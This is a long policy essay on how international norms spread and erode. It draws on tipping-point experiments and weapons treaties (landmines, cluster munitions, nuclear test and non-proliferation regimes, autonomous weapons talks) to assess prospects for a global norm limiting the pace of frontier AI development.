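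Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and in both, scholars identified the tipping point only afterward. Finnemore and Sikkink call the figure a tentative hypothesis and say that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. The suffrage count reflects causes other than imitation as well. France, Italy and Japan gave women the vote in 1944 and 1945, as war and occupation remade their governments, and India did so in its first constitution as an independent state.

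A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter also gives reason to doubt that any fixed fraction exists. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) lists the model, in which people act once a certain number of others have acted, among the field's foundations. Suppose ten states each join a norm after a set number of others have joined, and those numbers run from 0 to 9. The first state joins unprompted, the second joins because one state has, and so on until all ten have joined. If the second state instead waits for two others, the first state joins and nobody follows, although the other nine states are exactly as willing as before. Whether a norm spreads therefore depends on how reluctant particular states are, which a count of the states that have joined does not capture.

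Finnemore and Sikkink partly allow for this by counting states with moral standing as critical, along with those a norm cannot work without. South Africa under Nelson Mandela influenced other governments, especially in Africa, when it backed the landmine treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink do not think every critical state has to join, since the landmine norm spread without the United States. Petrova argues that opposition from great powers can even help a cascade to start.

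Women's suffrage offers some support for starting without the great powers. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. But a country that gave women the vote lost nothing if its neighbour refused, so there was no free-rider problem. Compliance also mostly meant passing the law, and anyone could see whether women were voting. A norm on the pace of AI development does have a free-rider problem, and compliance with it takes more than passing a law and is harder to observe.

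### A tipping point in the laboratory

The best-known experimental evidence comes from Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed both the same picture of a face, and each player typed a name for it. Each won ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer and never learned how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

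The researchers then had confederates, whom the other players could not identify, start using a different name and stick to it. Confederates made up less than 25 per cent of five groups and 25 per cent or slightly more of the other five. In the groups with fewer confederates, an average of 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name by the final round. In every group at or above 25 per cent, most ordinary players switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference.

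A simple model explains why the change is so abrupt. Each player uses whichever name came up most often in about the last twelve encounters. If a quarter of a large group is committed to the new name and nobody else has adopted it yet, a player has about a 1.4 per cent chance of having met it in at least seven of those twelve. If 15 per cent are committed, the chance is about 0.07 per cent. Players who switch by chance expose others to the new name, and the change becomes self-sustaining if enough of them switch. Otherwise they switch back. In the model, the tipping point for large groups is about 24 per cent committed, but it rises to about 40 per cent if players remember a hundred encounters.

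Centola and colleagues say that the 25 per cent figure is not universal. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports theoretical estimates of 10 to 40 per cent, and real-world claims ranging from 0.3 per cent for some changes in language and social behaviour to 30–40 per cent for gender conventions in company leadership.

### Why a name is weak evidence about restraint

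Players in the naming experiment risked only a few mismatches by switching, because a match on either name earned the same ten cents. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* reports simulations in which players prefer the old name. Each player considers both how likely a name is to match and how much a match is worth. If the old name is worth *r* times as much, the player switches only when the new name makes up more than *r*/(1 + *r*) of recent encounters. That threshold is half when the names are worth the same, two-thirds when the old one is worth twice as much, and nine-tenths when it is worth nine times as much. Centola and colleagues found that when the old name was worth twice as much, a committed minority could still establish the new one and needed to be only slightly larger.

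That is encouraging for costly norms, but only where people still want to match each other. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing was the best choice whatever the other side did, so the last state would still race even if all the others committed. The stag hunt is closer to the naming game, because each state does best by doing what the other does. The laboratory evidence is therefore relevant to a pace norm only if governments already believe the danger is severe.

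The confederates also had an easier task than a coalition would, because they followed instructions and lost nothing that mattered to them by failing to match. States that stopped training large models while others continued would bear losses every year, and their voters could force them to abandon the commitment. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes more generally that moving first in a collective action problem often means taking a loss, even when everybody has reason to change.

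In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, players' preferences drifted away from an established norm, and each player had to weigh the benefit of leaving it against the penalty for standing out. Players set that penalty too high, and harmful norms persisted. If racing is the norm among AI companies, a company that would rather slow down may likewise keep racing to avoid being penalized.

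### A limit that 150 states adopt

Suppose that 150 of the UN's 193 members adopt a limit on frontier training, but the United States and China do not. The norm then covers 78 per cent of members, well past the 65 states that make up a third. But those 150 states host at most 18 per cent of the world's AI computing, because an estimated 72 per cent is in the United States and 10 per cent is in China.

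| States that adopt the limit | Share of states | Share of AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| 150 states, without the United States and China | 78% | At most 18% |
| Every state except the United States | 99.5% | 28% |
| The United States and China | 1% | 82% |
| The United States alone | 0.5% | 72% |

If the goal is adoption by a third of all states, it makes sense to start with a broad coalition and go first to the governments with least to give up, since each counts the same as the United States. Reaching a third of the world's computing power requires starting with the United States, which has more than that alone, while all other countries combined have less. After the 150 states had adopted their limit, an American company could still train a model of any size at home, and would at most lose the use of data centres in those countries.

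Computing power is also an imperfect way to weight states. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous training run takes 1 per cent of the world's AI computing. An agreement between the United States and China would cover 82 per cent, but the remaining 18 per cent would be enough for up to eighteen such runs if someone could gather it in one place. Starting with the two leading states would restrain most of today's developers, but other states would still need to join later.

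For a reporting norm, the count by states would be the better guide, and 150 members would be a real achievement.

Treaty drafters can make either count a condition for a treaty to take effect. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the number of ratifications required is a useful proxy for critical mass. A frontier AI treaty could require ratification by 65 states and by the hosts of two-thirds of AI computing, combining both counts as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. Members would then not be bound until the treaty covered most AI computing, but the United States would have a veto. The plan by Conjecture and ControlAI avoids the veto by counting economic output and population instead, so it could take effect without covering any leading developer.

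### Adoption without compliance

A norm may change little even if the right states adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink measure a norm's strength separately from what states do. They treat American explanations of why the United States still needed landmines in Korea as evidence of a norm against landmines, because without one there would have been no need to explain. This is a sensible way to detect a norm, but a state can explain its violations and still continue them.

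Research on treaties finds a similar gap. In 2002 the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the human rights records of 166 countries and found that those that had ratified treaties often did no better than expected and sometimes did worse. Hathaway suggested that joining can relieve pressure for real change. In 2000, by contrast, the political scientist Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for ordinary trade were more likely to follow it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these countries were already different before they signed, partly because the Fund urged members to lift their restrictions before accepting the rule. After allowing for those differences, von Stein found that the commitment itself had little effect.

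The same problem would make the 150-state limit hard to judge. If none of those states has a company able to exceed the limit, all 150 comply from the first day, and their compliance is no evidence of how a state would behave once it had such a company.

Studies of norms have also tended to focus on successes. The ban on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986, looked like a new norm, but *Arrested Development* (2008) uses Finnemore and Sikkink's stages to explain why it never became established. The norm was ambiguous, it conflicted with other powerful norms, and no community of experts formed to support it. A pace norm could easily have the last two weaknesses, since governments also value economic growth and military strength, and some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" disagree about whether pacing is wise.

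### How norms weaken

An internalised norm can also decay. Ryder McKeown's *Norm regress* (2007) criticises scholars for studying only the progress of norms, and examines the ban on torture. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States tortured suspected terrorists and reinterpreted its legal duties to permit it. McKeown found that most of the world still accepted the ban, but warned that more torture by liberal states could undermine its legitimacy. In 2009, President Obama restored the prohibition on cruel treatment of detainees in one of his first official acts, but another election could lead to its reversal.

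Panke and Petersohn compared six cases in *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016) to find out why some norms die while others only shrink. A norm is most likely to die when its challengers are stronger than its defenders, the norm is precise, and circumstances are changing. A fixed limit on the operations used to train frontier AI meets the last two conditions, because it is precise and the technology changes every few months. But Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear, specific norms are more effective, and inspectors can check a number much more easily than a principle. A treaty could keep the number in an annex that members update often, so that an outdated limit does not discredit the whole agreement.

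*Why norms rarely die* disputes many reported deaths of norms, including the bans on torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. It argues that compliance rises and falls, and that states reinterpret norms or carve out exceptions without abandoning them. The disagreement is partly about measurement. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) finds that scholars reach competing conclusions because some look at a norm's legal status, some at compliance, and others at how far states agree on it. For a pace norm, compliance is the most important measure. A norm against torture can survive a violation and protect later prisoners, but one violation of a pace norm could create an AI system that nobody can control.

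### What a crisis can open

Finnemore and Sikkink also expect wars and depressions to make room for new norms, because such events discredit the ideas that people blame for them. In the Chatham House study *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) examine how a crisis might do the same for AI, and they expect little global coordination without one. They point out that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to binding nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already offered a place to negotiate.

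Other crises have led to less change. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which locked files and demanded a ransom, hit more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reformed how it handles such attacks, but little changed internationally because no international institution was responsible for them. COVID-19 was large enough to force cooperation but produced hardly any lasting arrangements for it. Governments argued about where the virus came from, treated experts as partisans and competed for vaccines.

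Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when:

- its cause is clear
- it harms all the major powers alike
- it falls in a field whose experts people trust
- institutions for coordinating already exist

An AI accident could easily fail the second condition. If a Chinese model caused damage in the United States, Washington might see a reason to tighten export controls and race harder, and Beijing might react the same way to damage from an American model. A shock can also strengthen one norm while weakening another, as the September 2001 attacks did with rules on terrorist financing and the ban on torture. Laboratory evidence is more encouraging for cases where people do see a danger as shared. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* describes a 30-day game in which a higher risk of collective loss produced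 stronger cooperative norms, which were also harder to erode when the risk later changed.

Because the opening after a crisis is short, Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have draft treaty texts ready. The drafters would settle a treaty's purpose, main duties and enforcement in advance, and write the rest as modules that fit different kinds of crisis. They would also agree on red lines that, once crossed, trigger specific responses. States could help draft the treaty without committing to sign it, which makes it easier to start. National AI safety institutes would receive formal duties in an emergency, so that people with technical knowledge had the authority to act.

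Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that warm the climate. A full draft existed years before governments were ready to agree. However, the United States led the drafting, and governments changed their positions gradually, without a sudden disaster. The amendment is good evidence for preparing early but weaker evidence that a critical state will adopt a text other countries wrote.

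A crisis also tends to concentrate power. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 wrote most of the new rules, and poorer countries hurt by the crash had little say in them. States without frontier AI could expect to have as little say after an AI disaster. That gives them a reason to draft norms now and to involve officials from Washington and Beijing while the talks still seem unimportant.

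## What weapons bans made without the great powers achieved

Campaigners for a broad coalition often point to three treaties that the United States, Russia and China never joined: the bans on antipersonnel landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017). Other states wrote them, hoping that disapproval from most of the world would eventually change what the great powers did. The landmine treaty has been in force for 27 years and has been tested by a war in Europe.

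### How the landmine treaty came about

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes near it, and it can stay live for decades after a war ends. In the mid-1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) estimated that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year, most of them civilians. Six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, with the American activist Jody Williams as coordinator.

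Governments first addressed landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. After three sessions between September 1995 and May 1996, they had agreed to restrict mines but not ban them. Mines had to be detectable, and those scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves, but a state could delay meeting these requirements for up to nine years.

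The campaign meanwhile attacked the military case for mines. A 1996 ICRC study of 26 conflicts found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, wrote to President Clinton in support of a ban. The political scientist Richard Price argued in 1998 that campaigners succeeded partly by shifting the burden of proof, so that armies had to show why they needed mines.

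In October 1996 Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa of about 50 governments sympathetic to a landmine ban. At the end, the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a finished treaty. A core group that included Austria, Belgium, Mexico, Norway and South Africa ran the talks alongside the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the ICRC, and Austria wrote the drafts. The Clinton administration preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which included Russia and China, but that body works by consensus and never opened negotiations on a ban.

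By June 1997, 97 governments had endorsed a total ban on antipersonnel mines. That was about half of all states, well past the one-third threshold that scholars associate with norm cascades. The final talks opened in Oslo in September, and delegates could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, the right to keep antipersonnel mines that protect anti-tank mines, a delay of up to nine years, and a right to withdraw during a war. The others refused, and the United States did not sign. Because of the two-thirds rule, it could not hold up the treaty until the others gave way, as it could have in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus.

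The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits using, stockpiling, producing and transferring antipersonnel mines, and obliges members to destroy their stocks, clear mined land and help victims, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. It took effect on 1 March 1999. States cannot opt out of particular duties when they join. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends.

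### What changed for landmines

By late 2025 the Mine Ban Treaty had 166 parties, and 94 of them had together destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor. Even without the great powers, the treaty got some states to give up large arsenals or export industries. Italy, for example, had been one of the world's biggest mine exporters.

More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor now lists 12 producers, all outside the Mine Ban Treaty, and finds that only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seem to be actively producing or developing the mines. Open trade between governments had almost stopped by the mid-1990s. By the late 2000s, Landmine Monitor was confirming new use by only a handful of governments a year, down from more than ten.

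The record on casualties is more mixed. The ICRC credits the treaty with reducing them dramatically. Researchers recorded about 9,200 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013, the lowest year. The early counts probably missed more victims than the later ones, so the true fall may have been larger. But ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the total had risen to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025.

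Much of the increase comes from countries that never joined the treaty. Myanmar had 1,891 of the casualties in 2025 and Syria 1,602, together half the total. In Syria, many of the victims were civilians returning home after the fall of the Assad government. Armed groups also make their own mines, which caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type. But factory-made antipersonnel mines injured or killed 1,540 people that year, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011, so the norm against the kind of mine that armies use has weakened too.

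Members' compliance has been good but not perfect. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying stocks by more than 15 years. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying new mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denies. Clearing land has been slower still, and only five countries have finished since 2014. But deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

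### The bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Many fail to explode on landing and then act like mines. After Israel scattered millions of bomblets over southern Lebanon in 2006, CCW members again failed to agree on a ban, and Norway started separate talks. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin. The United States did not take part but influenced the text through its allies, who insisted on a clause that lets members fight alongside non-members that use the weapons.

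Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have kept to it well. According to a 2026 convention paper, they had destroyed all the stockpiles they reported, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets in 42 countries. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any member since it joined. Vanuatu's accession in 2025 brought the number of parties to 112, according to DanChurchAid, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine are not among them.

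Cluster munitions have become more common outside the treaty that bans them. Russia and Ukraine have both used them since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine at least seven shipments between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Particle News' *New monitor report finds over 1200 civilian casualties from cluster munitions*. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, and in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026). Evidence also points to North Korean deliveries to Russia. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) counts 1,063 casualties in 2025, the second-highest annual total on record and more than three times the 314 in 2024.

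The treaty banning nuclear weapons came out of the UN General Assembly, and 122 states voted for it in July 2017. The nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, as did every NATO member except the Netherlands, which voted against the treaty. It bans possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021 and had 74 parties in late 2025. None of them had nuclear weapons to destroy, and nearly all had already promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any.

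The treaty's supporters aimed to make nuclear weapons shameful and never expected quick disarmament. They can point to the Dutch pension fund ABP, which said in 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, and to the G20 leaders, several of them from nuclear-armed states, who in 2022 declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". But in 2024 Russia widened the circumstances in which its doctrine allows nuclear use. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that about 12,200 warheads remained in early 2025 and that nearly all nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals.

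| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 1997 | 2008 | 2017 |
| Parties | 162 (November 2026) | 112 (September 2026) | 74 (late 2025) |
| Stocks that members destroyed | Over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions | None |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 | None |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including other explosive remnants | 1,063 | No use in war since 1945 |

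### Whether a ban can change states that stay out

Political scientist Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the landmine treaty and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, argues that a widely accepted treaty changes what counts as normal conduct even if the strongest states reject it. Members, campaigners and international organisations then judge all states by the new standard, including those that stayed out and have no legal duty to follow it. A great power that departs from the standard has to justify itself repeatedly and may have trouble operating alongside allies that are members.

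American policy on mines gives this argument its best support. In 2014 President Obama limited the use of antipersonnel mines to the defence of South Korea and said the United States would bring its policy elsewhere into line with a treaty it had not signed. The United States has not used these mines on any scale since 1991 and is one of the three largest donors to mine clearance. China, which is also outside the treaty, has regularly voted for General Assembly resolutions supporting it and says it has cut its stocks. More than 50 armed groups, which cannot join a treaty between states, have signed a pledge against mines that the Swiss organisation Geneva Call runs.

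Stigma has also reached the makers of cluster munitions. In 2016 the American company Textron announced that it would stop producing them, citing the political climate and falling orders. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) notes that Israel and Cambodia, neither of which belongs to the cluster munitions treaty, have protested what they believed were cluster munition attacks against them. Such protests are weak evidence of restraint, though, because any country under attack has reason to call its enemy's weapons illegitimate.

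The main difficulty for Bower is that the United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and last used them in quantity in 1991, years before the treaty existed. The campaign may deserve some credit for the export ban, but the treaty cannot have caused it. American forces also fought most of their later wars with air superiority and against weak armies, so they had little need for mines. The United States would have behaved the same way whether it gave up mines out of shame or because it did not want them, and we cannot observe the 2000s without the treaty to find out which.

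How countries outside the mine ban treaty act when they want the weapon is more informative. Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine. President Trump dropped Obama's restrictions in 2020 and President Biden restored them in 2022, but in November and December 2024 Biden's administration announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Landmine Monitor describes these as an apparent reversal of the 1992 export moratorium. The administration seems to have held its policy sincerely, but it gave Ukraine's need more weight.

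A weaker version of Bower's claim still holds. Disapproval makes governments more reluctant to use a weapon, but they will still use it if the military gain seems large enough. A government that expects AI to decide its next war would probably use it despite disapproval.

### The withdrawals since 2025

Russia's invasion of Ukraine also changed members' views of the treaties. Lithuania's parliament voted in 2024 to leave the cluster munitions treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, according to Cluster Munition Monitor. It was the first time a state had left either that treaty or the landmine treaty, and Human Rights Watch (2025) called it a major setback.

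The landmine treaty lost more members. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it, and two weeks later Finland said it planned to leave too. All five notified the UN that summer. The three Baltic states ceased to be members on 27 December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. ABC News reports that they cited the "security situation in our region". All five belong to NATO, and each borders Russia or its ally Belarus.

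Norway, another NATO member that borders Russia, has stayed in the mine ban treaty. It hosted the final negotiations in 1997 and later led the cluster munitions talks, so its leaders may have felt more responsible for the norm. Its border with Russia is also much shorter than Finland's. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, fifteen years after the treaty opened, and had kept their mines until then because of Russia. Many of the states that left were therefore those for which membership had always been the greatest burden.

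Ukraine's case is harder because it was already at war, and under the treaty its withdrawal could not take effect until the war ended. In July 2025 its government told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Landmine Monitor considers the suspension unlawful, and Switzerland decided in October 2025 to object formally, according to Counter-IED Report. Landmine Monitor reported growing signs of Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, and its 2026 edition found that Ukraine had been using mines.

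A treaty that forbids withdrawal during war is hard to defend to a country invaded by an enemy that never joined. But if members could leave when attacked, the ban on mines would apply only in peacetime, when armies have little use for them. For this reason, the delegates in Oslo refused the United States' request for a right to withdraw during war. Ukraine got around the clause, which shows how little a treaty's text can do if other members are unwilling to punish a sympathetic violator.

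At the end of 2026 the landmine treaty has 162 parties, because Lebanon joined after the 2025 count and the five others left. No country outside Russia's neighbourhood has yet followed them out, and new members are still joining, including Lebanon, which has its own history of war and mined land. A UN human rights office statement from June 2026, carried by YubaNet, noted that permanent members of the Security Council are still outside the treaty. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a paper prepared for members at its review conference in Laos in September 2026 acknowledged that the withdrawal and new transfers and use had challenged the convention's norms, and condemned any use.

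### Autonomous weapons

The closest AI parallel is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions. A coalition of campaign groups started Stop Killer Robots in 2013, when these weapons were mostly hypothetical, using the landmine campaign as a model and involving some of the same people. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons was a precedent for acting early, because CCW members agreed to it before any army deployed the weapons. The great powers accepted that ban, but they had little use for the lasers.

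CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of government experts. In 2023 they asked the group to work out, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft over several sessions. In September 2025, 42 states said the text was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

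Votes in the UN General Assembly have been more lopsided. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The United States supported that resolution under Biden and opposed the next one, in 2025, under Trump. In October 2026, 163 states backed another, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolutions call for talks and are not binding.

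The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, in the last weeks before UN Secretary-General António Guterres's deadline for a deal. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Le Poidevin (2026) had reported beforehand, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that the United States and Russia were likely to resist. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were among the CCW's 128 parties, they made up 77 per cent, enough to adopt a text under the two-thirds rule used in Oslo.

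Negotiations under the consensus rule achieved much less. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. On Thursday evening the main passages were still in dispute. On Friday the goal became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, and overnight it was reduced to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and by half past three delegates had removed the phrase and changed "negotiate" to "elaborate".

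Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts describe the same result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members will spend two more years working on a possible accord, with no commitment that it will bind anyone. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but accepted that others would view it less favorably. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators considered it better than nothing, and quotes no one who thought it was enough for the humanitarian groups.

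Løvold thinks states wanting rules must now look outside the CCW. They could hold separate talks, as Canada and Norway did, or use the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3 in April 2013, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. Either route could produce a treaty within a year or two, but it would almost certainly begin without Russia and the United States. Campaigners would then have to hope for the effect Bower describes, even though armies want this weapon far more than they want mines.

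Militaries want autonomous weapons because a drone that can find its own target keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link. Activists say armies have already used such drones in a few places, though not widely. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. Drones are also cheap, and because the autonomy is software, an inspector examining one might not be able to tell whether it needs a human operator.

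### Testing the bans for durability

Among the weapons bans made without the great powers, only the landmine and cluster munitions treaties attracted many of the states able to breach them. Almost any country with a factory can make a landmine, so about 40 former producers could give them up even though the great powers did not. Frontier AI looks more like nuclear weapons, which few states can build. The imagined 150-state limit on training would resemble the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, because hardly any of that treaty's members were able to do what it prohibits.

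When compliance became more burdensome, members mostly left openly rather than cheating in secret. Ukraine is the main exception, though it also announced what it was doing. Open withdrawal is useful because it gives a departing state's neighbours six months to react. A six-month notice period in a pace norm would be close to the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones. Rivals would have time to respond, but a departing company could use the same months to prepare its next training run.

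The landmine and cluster munitions treaties spread most easily among states with the least to lose by joining, and the members that left had the most to lose by staying. Both treaties have survived the war in Ukraine, but because of the war the mine ban no longer covers much of NATO's border with Russia, where armies are most likely to want mines. Changes of government have affected members' policies less than those of outsiders such as the United States, whose policy on mines reversed with each new president from 2014 to 2022 because it rested on presidential decisions that a successor could cancel.

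### What carries over to frontier AI

Campaigners against landmines could show photographs of victims, and a broad coalition could campaign similarly against AI harms that already have victims. Supporters of a norm on the pace of AI development have no victims to point to yet. An accident could change that, but the first one might be small enough for governments to explain away or too large to recover from.

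Mines and frontier AI differ even more in military value. Campaigners could find retired generals who thought mines nearly useless, and armies had other ways to defend a position. Frontier AI is valuable to armies and, unlike mines, also to businesses, hospitals and the public. Stigmatising the whole technology would therefore fail, so campaigners would have to target a practice, such as releasing a dangerous model without outside testing, and leave the rest of the industry alone.

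Members of the landmine treaty also destroyed their stockpiles. Finland blew up more than a million mines after it joined and must now buy or make replacements, so leaving takes money and time. An AI company that pauses training keeps its chips, staff and earlier models and could start again within days. An AI treaty could make leaving similarly slow and expensive only by requiring members to dismantle or lock up computing equipment, which is much more than any government has offered to give up.

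Rivals have a selfish reason to accept limits on frontier AI if they expect an AI disaster to hurt them both, as in the stag hunt. No landmine treaty could give Russia that reason, because a mine mostly hurts people other than the army that laid it. The drones debated in Geneva don't provide it either, because armies think of them as weapons to use on others.

The annual survey is the easiest part of the landmine campaign to copy. Since 1999, the campaign's researchers have counted victims, producers and violations in countries inside and outside the treaty, without waiting for any government's permission. AI incidents are harder to count because many happen inside companies, but a coalition of states without frontier AI developers could publish a survey of incidents on its members' territory within a year. The survey would include incidents involving American and Chinese developers whether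 or not their governments had joined.

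## What regimes led by the great powers achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the world's nuclear rules during the Cold War, while each had thousands of warheads for use against the other. Most other states joined later. The two governments also sponsored the ban on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it for about twenty years.

### The test ban of 1963

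In the 1950s, open-air nuclear tests spread fallout around the world, and researchers found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Governments without nuclear weapons were among the first to demand a halt to testing. Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for one in April 1954, after an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty that left out underground tests. It prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space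 and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory.

More than a hundred states signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty within months, but France and China refused. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and stopped after Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice. China continued until 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty ended most of the fallout that people had complained about but hardly slowed the arms race.

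For frontier AI, the testing norm is easier to check and so is closer to the ban on atmospheric tests, while the pace norm resembles a ban on underground tests, which the negotiators left out.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A state without nuclear weapons also started the campaign to stop their spread. Ireland raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty. Serious drafting began only when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted one. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that let West Germany share control of NATO's nuclear weapons, and the United States eventually gave up its plans to share control. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva.

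Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons then won changes to the draft. The final text obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and strengthens everyone's right to peaceful nuclear technology. The original draft had no end date, but the final treaty was to last 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. A photograph in Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) shows the American ambassador and the Soviet foreign minister signing it in Moscow on 1 July 1968.

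The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. France and China did not join until 1992. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and the promise of disarmament talks. They also get some assurance that their neighbours will not build the bomb, which for many of them may have mattered more than reactors.

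The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect only after ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states. It therefore needed both the critical states and a wide membership, and it met both conditions in March 1970.

### The suppliers' club

India stayed out of the treaty and in May 1974 exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The treaty had left much of what exporters could sell, and on what conditions, open to their interpretation. Seven of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada) began meeting in London in 1975 and published common export guidelines in 1978. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

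The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, and its guidelines are not a treaty. Its small size let it include France, a major exporter that at the time refused to join the NPT. Since 1992 members have generally sold reactors and fuel only to states that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. Many developing countries see the group as a cartel that withholds some of the technology the NPT promised them.

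In 2008 the United States persuaded the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the group's guidelines, even though India's nuclear test had led them to form the group. If a club of chip suppliers enforced AI safety rules, as Belfield proposes, its leading member could likewise seek exemptions for friendly countries.

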